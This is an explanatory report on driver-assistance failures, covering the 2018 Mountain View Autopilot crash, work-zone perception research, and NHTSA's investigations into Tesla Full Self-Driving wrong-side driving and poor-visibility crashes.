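One faded line can be enough to mislead a car. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane at a motorway exit where one line was worn. It hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash mainly from the car's own records. Its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), describes a Model X running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot combined a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. A vision system detected the lane lines and predicted where the lane went, and other components steered accordingly, rather than a single network turning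 images into steering commands. The driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

### The exit at Mountain View

Southbound US Highway 101 has seven lanes at this point. The leftmost is a carpool lane that exits to the left. The Tesla was in the lane beside it, a carpool lane that stays on the highway. A gore, a paved triangle that isn't meant for traffic, separates these two lanes. It is 192 metres long and widens to 5.3 metres at the barrier. A crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to absorb an impact, covers the end of the barrier.

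A single white line separated the Tesla's lane from the exit lane on its left, then split in two to form the edges of the gore between them. The right-hand line, which marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was faded along the first half of the gore. The left-hand line, which marked the exit lane, was easier to see. The gore had no diagonal stripes between the lines.

### The last ten seconds

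The table shows selected entries from the car's records. The last column is a calculation that assumes the gore widens evenly.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to attenuator | Speed | Steering wheel | Gap to car ahead | Width of gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 286 m | 106 km/h | 1.3° left | 26 m | – |
| 6.9 | 199 m | 103 km/h | 1.6° left | 26 m | – |
| 5.9 | 171 m | 103 km/h | 5.6° left | 25 m | 0.6 m |
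| 4.9 | 142 m | 102 km/h | 0.8° left | 25 m | 1.4 m |
| 3.9 | 114 m | 100 km/h | 0.3° right | none detected | 2.2 m |
| 2.9 | 86 m | 100 km/h | 1.1° right | none detected | 2.9 m |
| 1.9 | 58 m | 105 km/h | 1.0° right | none detected | 3.7 m |
| 0.9 | 28 m | 110 km/h | 3.8° left | none detected | 4.6 m |
| 0 | 0 m | 114 km/h | – | – | 5.3 m |

Autosteer turned left just after the gore began. Two seconds later, the car was roughly centred between the gore's two edge lines, which were barely further apart than the car was wide. The car it had been following stayed in the carpool lane, so Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead and accelerated towards its set speed of 121 km/h without giving a warning or braking.

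Autosteer used the vehicle ahead as well as the lane lines, but the Tesla turned left out of its lane while that vehicle was still in view. Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, a car ahead of another Tesla on Autopilot had changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The second Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck at 50 km/h. Both Teslas would have avoided crashing if they had followed the vehicle ahead.

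The Tesla's collision warning and automatic braking were designed to recognise vehicles, not objects such as the attenuator. The Berkeley planner's safety controller had the same limitation when its simulated car hit a fence.

### What the vision system got wrong

The NTSB concluded that Autosteer left the lane because the vision software couldn't track the lane accurately, but it couldn't establish exactly why the tracking failed. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, picked up the stronger line on the left of the gore, or both.

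Judging by the car's path, the software probably came to treat the gore itself as a lane, with a white line on each side. At 114 metres from the attenuator, the centre of the gore was about 2.9 metres left of the true lane centre. If the software had only mistaken the gore's left-hand line for the left edge of its own 3.7-metre lane, the middle of that false lane would have been 1.1 metres left. This is inferred from the geometry and isn't a finding of the investigation.

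The low morning sun, 6 degrees to the left of the camera's forward direction, may also have contributed. It caused only minor glare for a human driver, and investigators could see the lines when they drove the road a few days later. They couldn't determine how the sun had affected the cameras.

Autosteer had already made similar mistakes on 27 February and 19 March, when it turned left in what appeared to be the same place. The driver corrected it within two seconds both times, and on 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again. A one-off fault is therefore unlikely, but the effect of the faded line can't be separated from that of the sun, because all three events happened on his morning drive to work.

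Nine days before the crash, Tesla had released new software meant to improve the recognition of faded lines, among other things. Thirteen attempts to send it to this car failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB says it is unknown whether Tesla's software changes would have prevented the crash. California later painted stripes inside the gore, but Tesla said these would not have affected the software in the car at the time.

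### The driver and the damaged barrier

The driver didn't brake or steer, and Autosteer detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with active play. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him. It listed both Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond in the probable cause, and attributed his failure to distraction and overreliance on the system.

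Autopilot did little to keep the driver's attention on the road. When following another car on a motorway, it allowed up to three minutes without detectable force on the steering wheel before its first visual alert. It had warned him earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes. In June 2018, Tesla shortened the time allowed before alerts and added an immediate alert if the driver's hands are off the wheel when the system detects unusual lane lines, or neither a valid lane nor a car ahead.

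A Toyota had already crushed the attenuator on 12 March, hitting it at more than 120 km/h, and that driver survived. The highway patrol didn't report the damage to the state's road agency, whose workers discovered it eight days later. They put out cones and a plastic barricade, but the attenuator was not replaced until three days after the Tesla crash. The NTSB found that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

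Vehicles had hit this attenuator at least five times in the three years before the crash, and its repair record was the worst of any left exit in the district. The exit was evidently difficult for human drivers too.

### Could the route have kept the car out of the gore?

The driver's route continued along Highway 101, but Autosteer relied on the vision system to predict the lane, so an active navigation route would probably have made no difference to this version of Autopilot. A system that used the route could have avoided the crash, depending on the form of the route information.

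The car drove into the gore, the area between the highway and the exit lane. A command to stay on the highway would have ruled out the exit lane, but if the vision system has misidentified the gore as the continuing lane, the car can follow the command and still hit the barrier. A command could help a network that steers between the branches of a fork because it averages them, but nothing in the investigation suggests that this happened here.

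An ordinary map would have been a poor guide to the lane. If the map draws the southbound road as one line down the middle of its seven lanes, that line is two lanes to the right of the carpool lane, or about 7.4 metres away. The car would need a map that shows individual lanes, and would need to know its own position accurately enough to use it.

The accuracy required depends on whether the map has to keep the car in its lane or only detect that it has left. A Model X is about 2 metres wide, so it has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side in a 3.7-metre lane. This is the same margin as in the earlier freeway example, so steering by the map alone would again require keeping the standard deviation of the combined map and position error to roughly 0.3 metres.

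Detecting the mistake is easier. When the car was 114 metres from the attenuator, the centre of the gore was 2.9 metres from the centre of the correct lane. Software that assigned each position reading to the closer centre would get it wrong if the sideways error exceeded half that distance, about 1.5 metres, towards the other centre. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.47 metres, this would happen once in a thousand readings. With a phone-quality standard deviation of 2 metres, it would happen in almost one reading in four.

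There was still time to stop at that point. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop. With a one-second delay, it needs 76 metres, well under the 114 metres available. A map accurate to half a metre could therefore have prevented the collision, even if it couldn't have kept the car out of the gore.

A much less precise map could also have helped by showing that the lane the car had apparently detected was implausible. The highway's lanes are between 3.5 and 3.9 metres wide, but the gore was only 2.2 metres wide when the car was centred in it. Checking lane width requires the car's rough position along the road, but not its position within the lane. Lanes narrow and widen near exits, so the check would need some tolerance, and using it to alert the driver might be safer than using it to steer.

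### When the map and the lines are both out of date

At Mountain View, a current lane map would have matched the painted lines. In a work zone, however, the map usually shows the road as it was before the work began. Old lines may remain visible beside temporary ones, while cones or drums mark a third path.

A very precise map can be harmful when a work zone shifts the lanes. If drums move a 3.6-metre lane sideways by more than 85 centimetres, a car 1.9 metres wide that stays in the centre of its mapped lane will cross the edge of the temporary one. More accurate positioning would not help, because the mapped path is itself wrong. An ordinary route can still be useful, since the car usually has to continue along the same road, but a detour makes the route wrong too.

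In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) point out that work zones don't follow the usual layout of lanes and pavements, and that temporary rules can replace the normal ones. In one of their examples, a worker holds up a stop sign and turns it to "slow" once an oncoming truck has passed. The car's path stays the same, and only the sign shows when the car may proceed.

Work zones are also rare in driving data. nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, has only 19 sequences that contain one. A network trained on such data has few examples from which to learn when cones should take priority over lane markings. If the examples are too similar, it can also learn the wrong rule, as probably happened with PlanT 2.0, which swerved for cones that weren't in its way.

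### Detecting the work zone

Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 7,416 work zone images from 18 American cities. They marked 15 types of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards, and recorded the text and symbols on temporary signs. They compared general-purpose detectors, which are meant to find any object named in words, with Mask R-CNN, an older detector they trained on the new images. The table gives the better result in each group.

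| Test | General-purpose detectors | Trained on ROADWork |
|---|---|---|
| Work-zone objects, average precision | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Types of temporary sign, average precision | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Work-zone images found in BDD100K | 32 | 411 |
| Share of flagged BDD100K images that were correct | 52.4% | 84.9% |

Training on work zones made a large difference, but an average precision of 30 out of 100 still means many missed, false or badly placed detections. The basic version of the trained detector did worse on small objects, scoring 16 compared with 44 for large ones. Small objects in a road scene are often distant, and the car needs to detect them early to change lanes in time.

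The last two rows come from a search through BDD100K, a large set of driving images. The software flagged an image if it detected at least three work-zone objects of at least two types, covering at least a tenth of the picture. This rule is useful for collecting training images, but a car that applied it might recognise a work zone only at close range. The figures also don't show how many work zones the search missed.

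A detector may do worse in a new city because barriers and panels look different there. Adding images from more cities raised average precision by 7.4 points. Methods for adapting a detector without labelled images from the new city didn't help much.

Signs could show a car how the route has changed, but they are hard to read from a distance. A text reader got 56 per cent of words right overall but only 13 per cent on small signs, the ones a car most needs to read early. Cutting out the detected signs and enlarging them raised accuracy on small signs to only 34.5 per cent.

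These models date from 2017 to 2023, so newer ones may do better. Nearly all the images were taken in daylight and good weather, so the results provide little evidence of how the models perform in work zones at night.

### Predicting a path through it

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a network could predict the path a human driver took through a work zone. They reconstructed the path from video, projected it onto the image and marked 20 evenly spaced points along it. They then gave the image and the first five points to YNet, a network designed to predict where pedestrians will walk. YNet had to predict the goal, which was the last point, and the path to it.

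The error is the angle between the predicted and real points, as seen from the camera. The right-hand column below converts that angle into metres for a point 30 metres away, assuming the error is entirely sideways.

| Angular error less than | Share of path predictions | Largest sideways error at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 75.3% | 0.26 m |
| 1° | 87.2% | 0.52 m |
| 2° | 93% | 1.05 m |
| 5° | 97.3% | 2.6 m |

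A car with 85 centimetres to spare on each side could tolerate an error of about 1.6 degrees at that distance. Between 7 and 13 per cent of the predictions had a larger error. This comparison is rough, because real points lie at many distances and part of the error is along the road.

YNet predicted paths more accurately when the part that labels the image had been trained on ROADWork rather than on ordinary street scenes without work-zone objects. The share of path predictions within half a degree rose from 67.2 to 75.3 per cent, and the share of goals within the same margin rose from 43.7 to 53.6 per cent. Both versions had trained on paths through work zones, so the difference comes from how well they recognised what was in the image.

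The test is easier than driving in one important way, because it gives the network information that a car approaching a work zone wouldn't have. The camera faces forward, so the five points the network receives appear to lie ahead of the car, on the path the driver went on to take. They can show which side of the cones to start on. On a real road, a route line from an outdated map could give the car the wrong points.

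YNet failed in heavily blocked work zones, where it would have been most useful. It also sometimes chose the vehicle in front as its goal. In one sequence it predicted a path that would have hit work-zone objects, then corrected it when the car was closer. The network wasn't controlling the car, so the test doesn't show whether a car following its predictions would have had room to change course.

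The *WorkIng* benchmark tested two newer planners in closed-loop simulations of work zones. Both still had considerable difficulty, but their scores don't separate errors caused by conflicting lines from other errors.

### A closed motorway at Fairfield

Emergency services also close lanes without repainting them. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* (2026), the highway patrol had marked the closure with flares and cones, and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing.

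The driver told investigators that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on, and that the police had not released the car's model or software version. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) nevertheless presents its use as fact. The car's data could show whether the system was on, but until that is known, the crash can't count as evidence of how the system handles cones.

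If the system was driving, better route information of the usual kind would hardly have helped, because the permanent lane lines and any ordinary map would presumably have led into the closed lanes. The car would have needed to recognise the cones, flares and lights, or receive a live report of the closure.

In August 2021, the US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into similar crashes, in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. It started with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023. According to Digital Trends, the remedy made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and let the car suspend Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures could make a driver more likely to notice a closed lane, but they wouldn't make the car better at recognising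 one.

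## Vehicles on public roads that crossed the yellow line

Tesla's 2023 recall dealt with drivers who failed to pay attention. NHTSA has since begun to examine mistakes by the driving system itself. On 7 October 2025, it opened investigation PE25012 into alleged traffic violations by Full Self-Driving (FSD), including driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars.

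When FSD is on, the driver still has to watch the road and is responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA wants to know whether FSD sometimes makes an illegal manoeuvre too suddenly for an attentive driver to prevent it. The reason for the manoeuvre is harder to find out, and the public documents contain little about it.

### What the reports allege

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, draws on public complaints, media reports and Tesla's crash reports. Under a standing order, manufacturers must report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

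| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

These are allegations, and the groups overlap because some complaints describe more than one failure. The table's total of 58 matches NHTSA's total number of incidents only by coincidence. The complaints in the table add up to 42, but NHTSA had received 44, so at least two belong to none of the three groups. The crash reports add up to 12, but NHTSA lists only 11, so it must have counted at least one twice.

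Across all 58 incidents there were 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and nobody died. NHTSA doesn't give the number of injuries for wrong-side driving.

In the second group, some cars allegedly entered the opposing lanes during or just after a turn. Others crossed double yellow lines while going straight, and others tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite wrong-way signs. The Berkeley planner left its route to avoid having a yellow line on its right, whereas many of these cars allegedly drove with one on their right.

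Missing paint inside junctions could have contributed to the errors during turns. It is less likely to explain why a car crossed a double yellow line on a straight road, although the line could have been worn or hard to see. In the third group, the cars allegedly used the wrong lane despite markings or signals. The reports are therefore mostly about markings that the car misread or did not follow, and they provide little evidence about unmarked roads.

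### Why the counts give no rate

NHTSA hears about most wrong-side driving only if somebody complains. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a June 2026 letter that the standing order doesn't cover traffic violations without a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A Tesla that crosses the yellow line and returns without hitting anything therefore produces no crash report, which probably explains why the second group contains 18 complaints and only two crash reports.

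The crash reports may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, describes many Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash, so some crashes from the months before October 2025 might not have been in NHTSA's files when it opened PE25012.

Complaints can be wrong too. A driver may have switched FSD off without noticing, or may mistake a legal manoeuvre for an illegal one. For example, a car can legally cross a yellow line to enter a shared left-turn lane.

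The 22 reports in the second group amount to about one for every 131,000 cars in the investigation. This ratio isn't a useful measure of risk, because some owners use FSD every day and others hardly use it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven with FSD on, which would at least allow a rate per mile.

Tesla's published crash statistics may leave out crashes that follow a wrong-side manoeuvre. According to the senators, Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. If a driver takes over in the opposing lane and crashes ten seconds later, the crash falls within NHTSA's 30-second window but not within Tesla's.

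### Questions about lines, maps and lanes

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from 58 two months earlier. NHTSA doesn't break the new total down by type of violation. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints, so the increase doesn't show that FSD had become worse.

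For every incident, Tesla has to give the time and location, the FSD software version and the version of the map data for that place. It also has to hand over the available vehicle logs and video, including recordings of the centre display.

For incidents with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA also wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should cover:

- how FSD classified the lane lines, lane arrows and wrong-way signs, whether it was right, and whether this conflicted with the map
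- which movement FSD planned and which lane it was aiming for
- when it used the turn signals and what it showed the driver
- how the driver steered, braked and accelerated

At most five of the 22 wrong-side reports would get such a timeline. Only three of the first 44 complaints involved a crash, and the limit of five assumes that all three were about wrong-side driving. For the other reports, investigators would have to work out the sequence of events from the logs and video.

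NHTSA also asks how FSD uses map data and sensors to locate the car and decide what to do, and how it handles conflicts between the two. But NHTSA doesn't mention navigation or the planned route anywhere in the letter. FSD's target lane shows where the system planned to drive, but not whether it was following its route, passing another vehicle or making a mistake. Tesla might still include the route in its general description of the system or in the logs.

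Many of the remaining questions are about the driver. A car that starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane and changes lanes in four seconds at a steady sideways speed reaches the line in just under one second. Unless FSD announces the lane change beforehand, even a driver with both hands on the wheel could easily react too late to keep the car on its own side.

### One crossing, four possible causes

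Suppose a Tesla is driving on a two-lane road with a double yellow centre line. A left-turn lane opens shortly before the next junction, but cars waiting to go straight have backed up past the opening. The Tesla crosses the double yellow line and drives 20 metres in the oncoming lane to reach the turn lane. At 50 km/h, this takes about 1.4 seconds.

A witness would see the same manoeuvre whichever of the following causes was responsible. (This example is invented, and so are the log entries.)

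| Cause | Lines in the log | Route and map in the log | Would better route information help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread line | Double yellow line missing, or classified as an ordinary lane divider | Correct | Only if it included a lane-level map |
| Wrong map | Correct | Turn lane starts 20 metres too early | Yes |
| Late lane change | Correct | Route changes to a left turn just before the car pulls out | Yes, if the change came earlier |
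| Planning error | Correct | Correct the whole time | No |

In the last case, the system has all the information it needs and still chooses an illegal path. A network trained on recorded driving could learn this from human drivers, who also cross the line to get past a queue.

The cause is just as ambiguous when a car turns into the wrong carriageway. A car turning left from a side street onto a divided American road has to cross the nearer carriageway and enter the farther one. If it turns into the nearer one, it may have missed the wrong-way signs, its map may show the divided road as a single two-way street, or it may have had the correct route and turned too early. The command "turn left" would be correct in all three cases.

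Correct route information could even contribute to the lane violations in the third group. If the route goes straight but the car is stuck in a left-turn lane, following the route means breaking the law. The car should usually turn left and find a new route, much as a car in CARLA would often do better to miss its motorway exit. A more accurate route wouldn't teach the car to do that, although an earlier instruction might have put it in the correct lane.

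### Records that could separate the causes

The timeline NHTSA requested would identify some of these causes. A log showing that FSD classified the double yellow line as an ordinary lane divider would suggest a perception error. If FSD classified the line correctly but the map showed a turn lane where there was none, the map would be the most likely cause.

A late lane change is harder to identify without the route. Suppose the log shows that FSD started aiming for the left-turn lane three seconds before it crossed the yellow line. If the route changed half a second before that, the change probably triggered the manoeuvre. If the route had included the left turn for the past minute, the planner had plenty of time and acted late. The two cases would look the same in a log that recorded only the target lane.

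Even if a log shows the correct lines, the planner may not have used them. In CARLA, TransFuser produced a fairly accurate picture of the road but still planned a path across the bend. If the same is possible in FSD, its display could show the correct lines while its planner gives them too little weight.

Investigators could test this by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software version and changing one thing at a time. They could correct the map, remove the left turn from the route or make the yellow line clearer in the images. If the planned path stays in its lane only after one of these changes, the element they changed probably contributed to the error. The replay is reliable only for the first moments, because once the new path departs from the one the car drove, the images no longer match what its cameras would have recorded. Such replays would fall under NHTSA's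 request for all of Tesla's tests and simulations related to the alleged violations.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the local authorities, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable there, and it understands that Tesla has since taken action at that junction. NHTSA doesn't describe what Tesla changed, so its account doesn't show whether the fault was in the map, the recognition of the signals or something else.

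The software and map versions could help narrow down why a vehicle drove on the wrong side of the road. If the errors at a junction stop after a map update while the software stays the same, the old map probably caused them. If they stop after a software update while the map stays the same, the map probably wasn't the only cause. Repeated errors alone are weaker evidence. At Mountain View, for example, the earlier steering errors didn't settle the cause of the crash.

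### Tesla's answers

Tesla's reply was due by 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the questions several times. According to NHTSA's first *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, Tesla had searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and employees still had to check 8,313 records by hand. At Tesla's estimated pace of about 300 a day, that would take almost 28 working days.

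Tesla also expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions. At that pace, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks if each described a separate incident. Tesla objected that it had to answer two other large NHTSA requests at the same time and that the deadline overlapped with the holidays.

In February, NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to convert and upload the data files and video for each incident. In early March, it moved the deadline for Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April.

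On 20 March, NHTSA agreed to a schedule in which Tesla would deliver the main data by 27 March, and the crash timelines and last explanations by 17 April. Tesla could submit a written account of any crash for which that data wasn't available. The memo doesn't give the number of these crashes, but a written account from the manufacturer would be a poor basis for deciding whether the system misread a line or the map was wrong.

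Tesla's answers don't appear to be public, and they may stay that way. In another FSD investigation, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version is available. In *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Land Line counted 55 documents on that investigation's page, nearly all of them fully redacted or requests for redaction.

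### A median crossing with the details removed

The published crash reports are also too incomplete to settle the cause. Lambert (October 2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's crash data listed driver assistance as engaged, but the company had redacted details of the crash. It isn't known whether this crash is part of PE25012.

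A car can cross a median because its software misjudges the lane, or because the driver turns the wheel or swerves to avoid something. A report that the system was "engaged" doesn't rule out the driver as the cause, because the system need only have been on at some point in the 30-second reporting window. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 800 metres in that time, so the driver could have taken over well before the median.

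TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes how Tesla redacted its reports on two other crashes. Tesla blacked out the description of events, the software version and the entry on whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, all as confidential business information. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts them and ask why NHTSA allows it.

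### The separate investigation of poor visibility

In a separate case, EA26002, NHTSA is investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. The findings from that case don't apply to PE25012. It covers 3,203,754 cars and grew out of an evaluation that NHTSA opened in October 2024. The evidence includes nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA found that FSD didn't detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or failed to detect it at all.

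The summary of the wrong-side reports in PE25012 doesn't mention poor visibility, and treating the nine crashes as evidence of misread lane lines would be a mistake. A single incident could in principle be relevant to both investigations, though, because glare or fog can hide a yellow line as well as a vehicle.

The two investigations have also reached different stages. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis, which involves more technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers. According to Electrek, this is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it usually takes up to 18 months.

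PE25012 began as a preliminary evaluation, the earlier stage at which NHTSA looks for signs of a possible defect. Digital Trends' overview of the Tesla investigations, written after the Fairfield crash in October 2026, lists PE25012's opening but no upgrade or closure. The investigation still appeared to be open at the same stage in early December, after 14 months. The visibility case took 17 months to reach the next stage, so the lack of an upgrade is little indication of how strong the evidence is.

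A recall wouldn't necessarily show why the cars crossed the line, because NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect includes inadequate warnings to the driver as well as the violations. A recall could therefore require earlier or clearer warnings without establishing whether FSD had misread the markings, followed a wrong map or planned badly with correct information.
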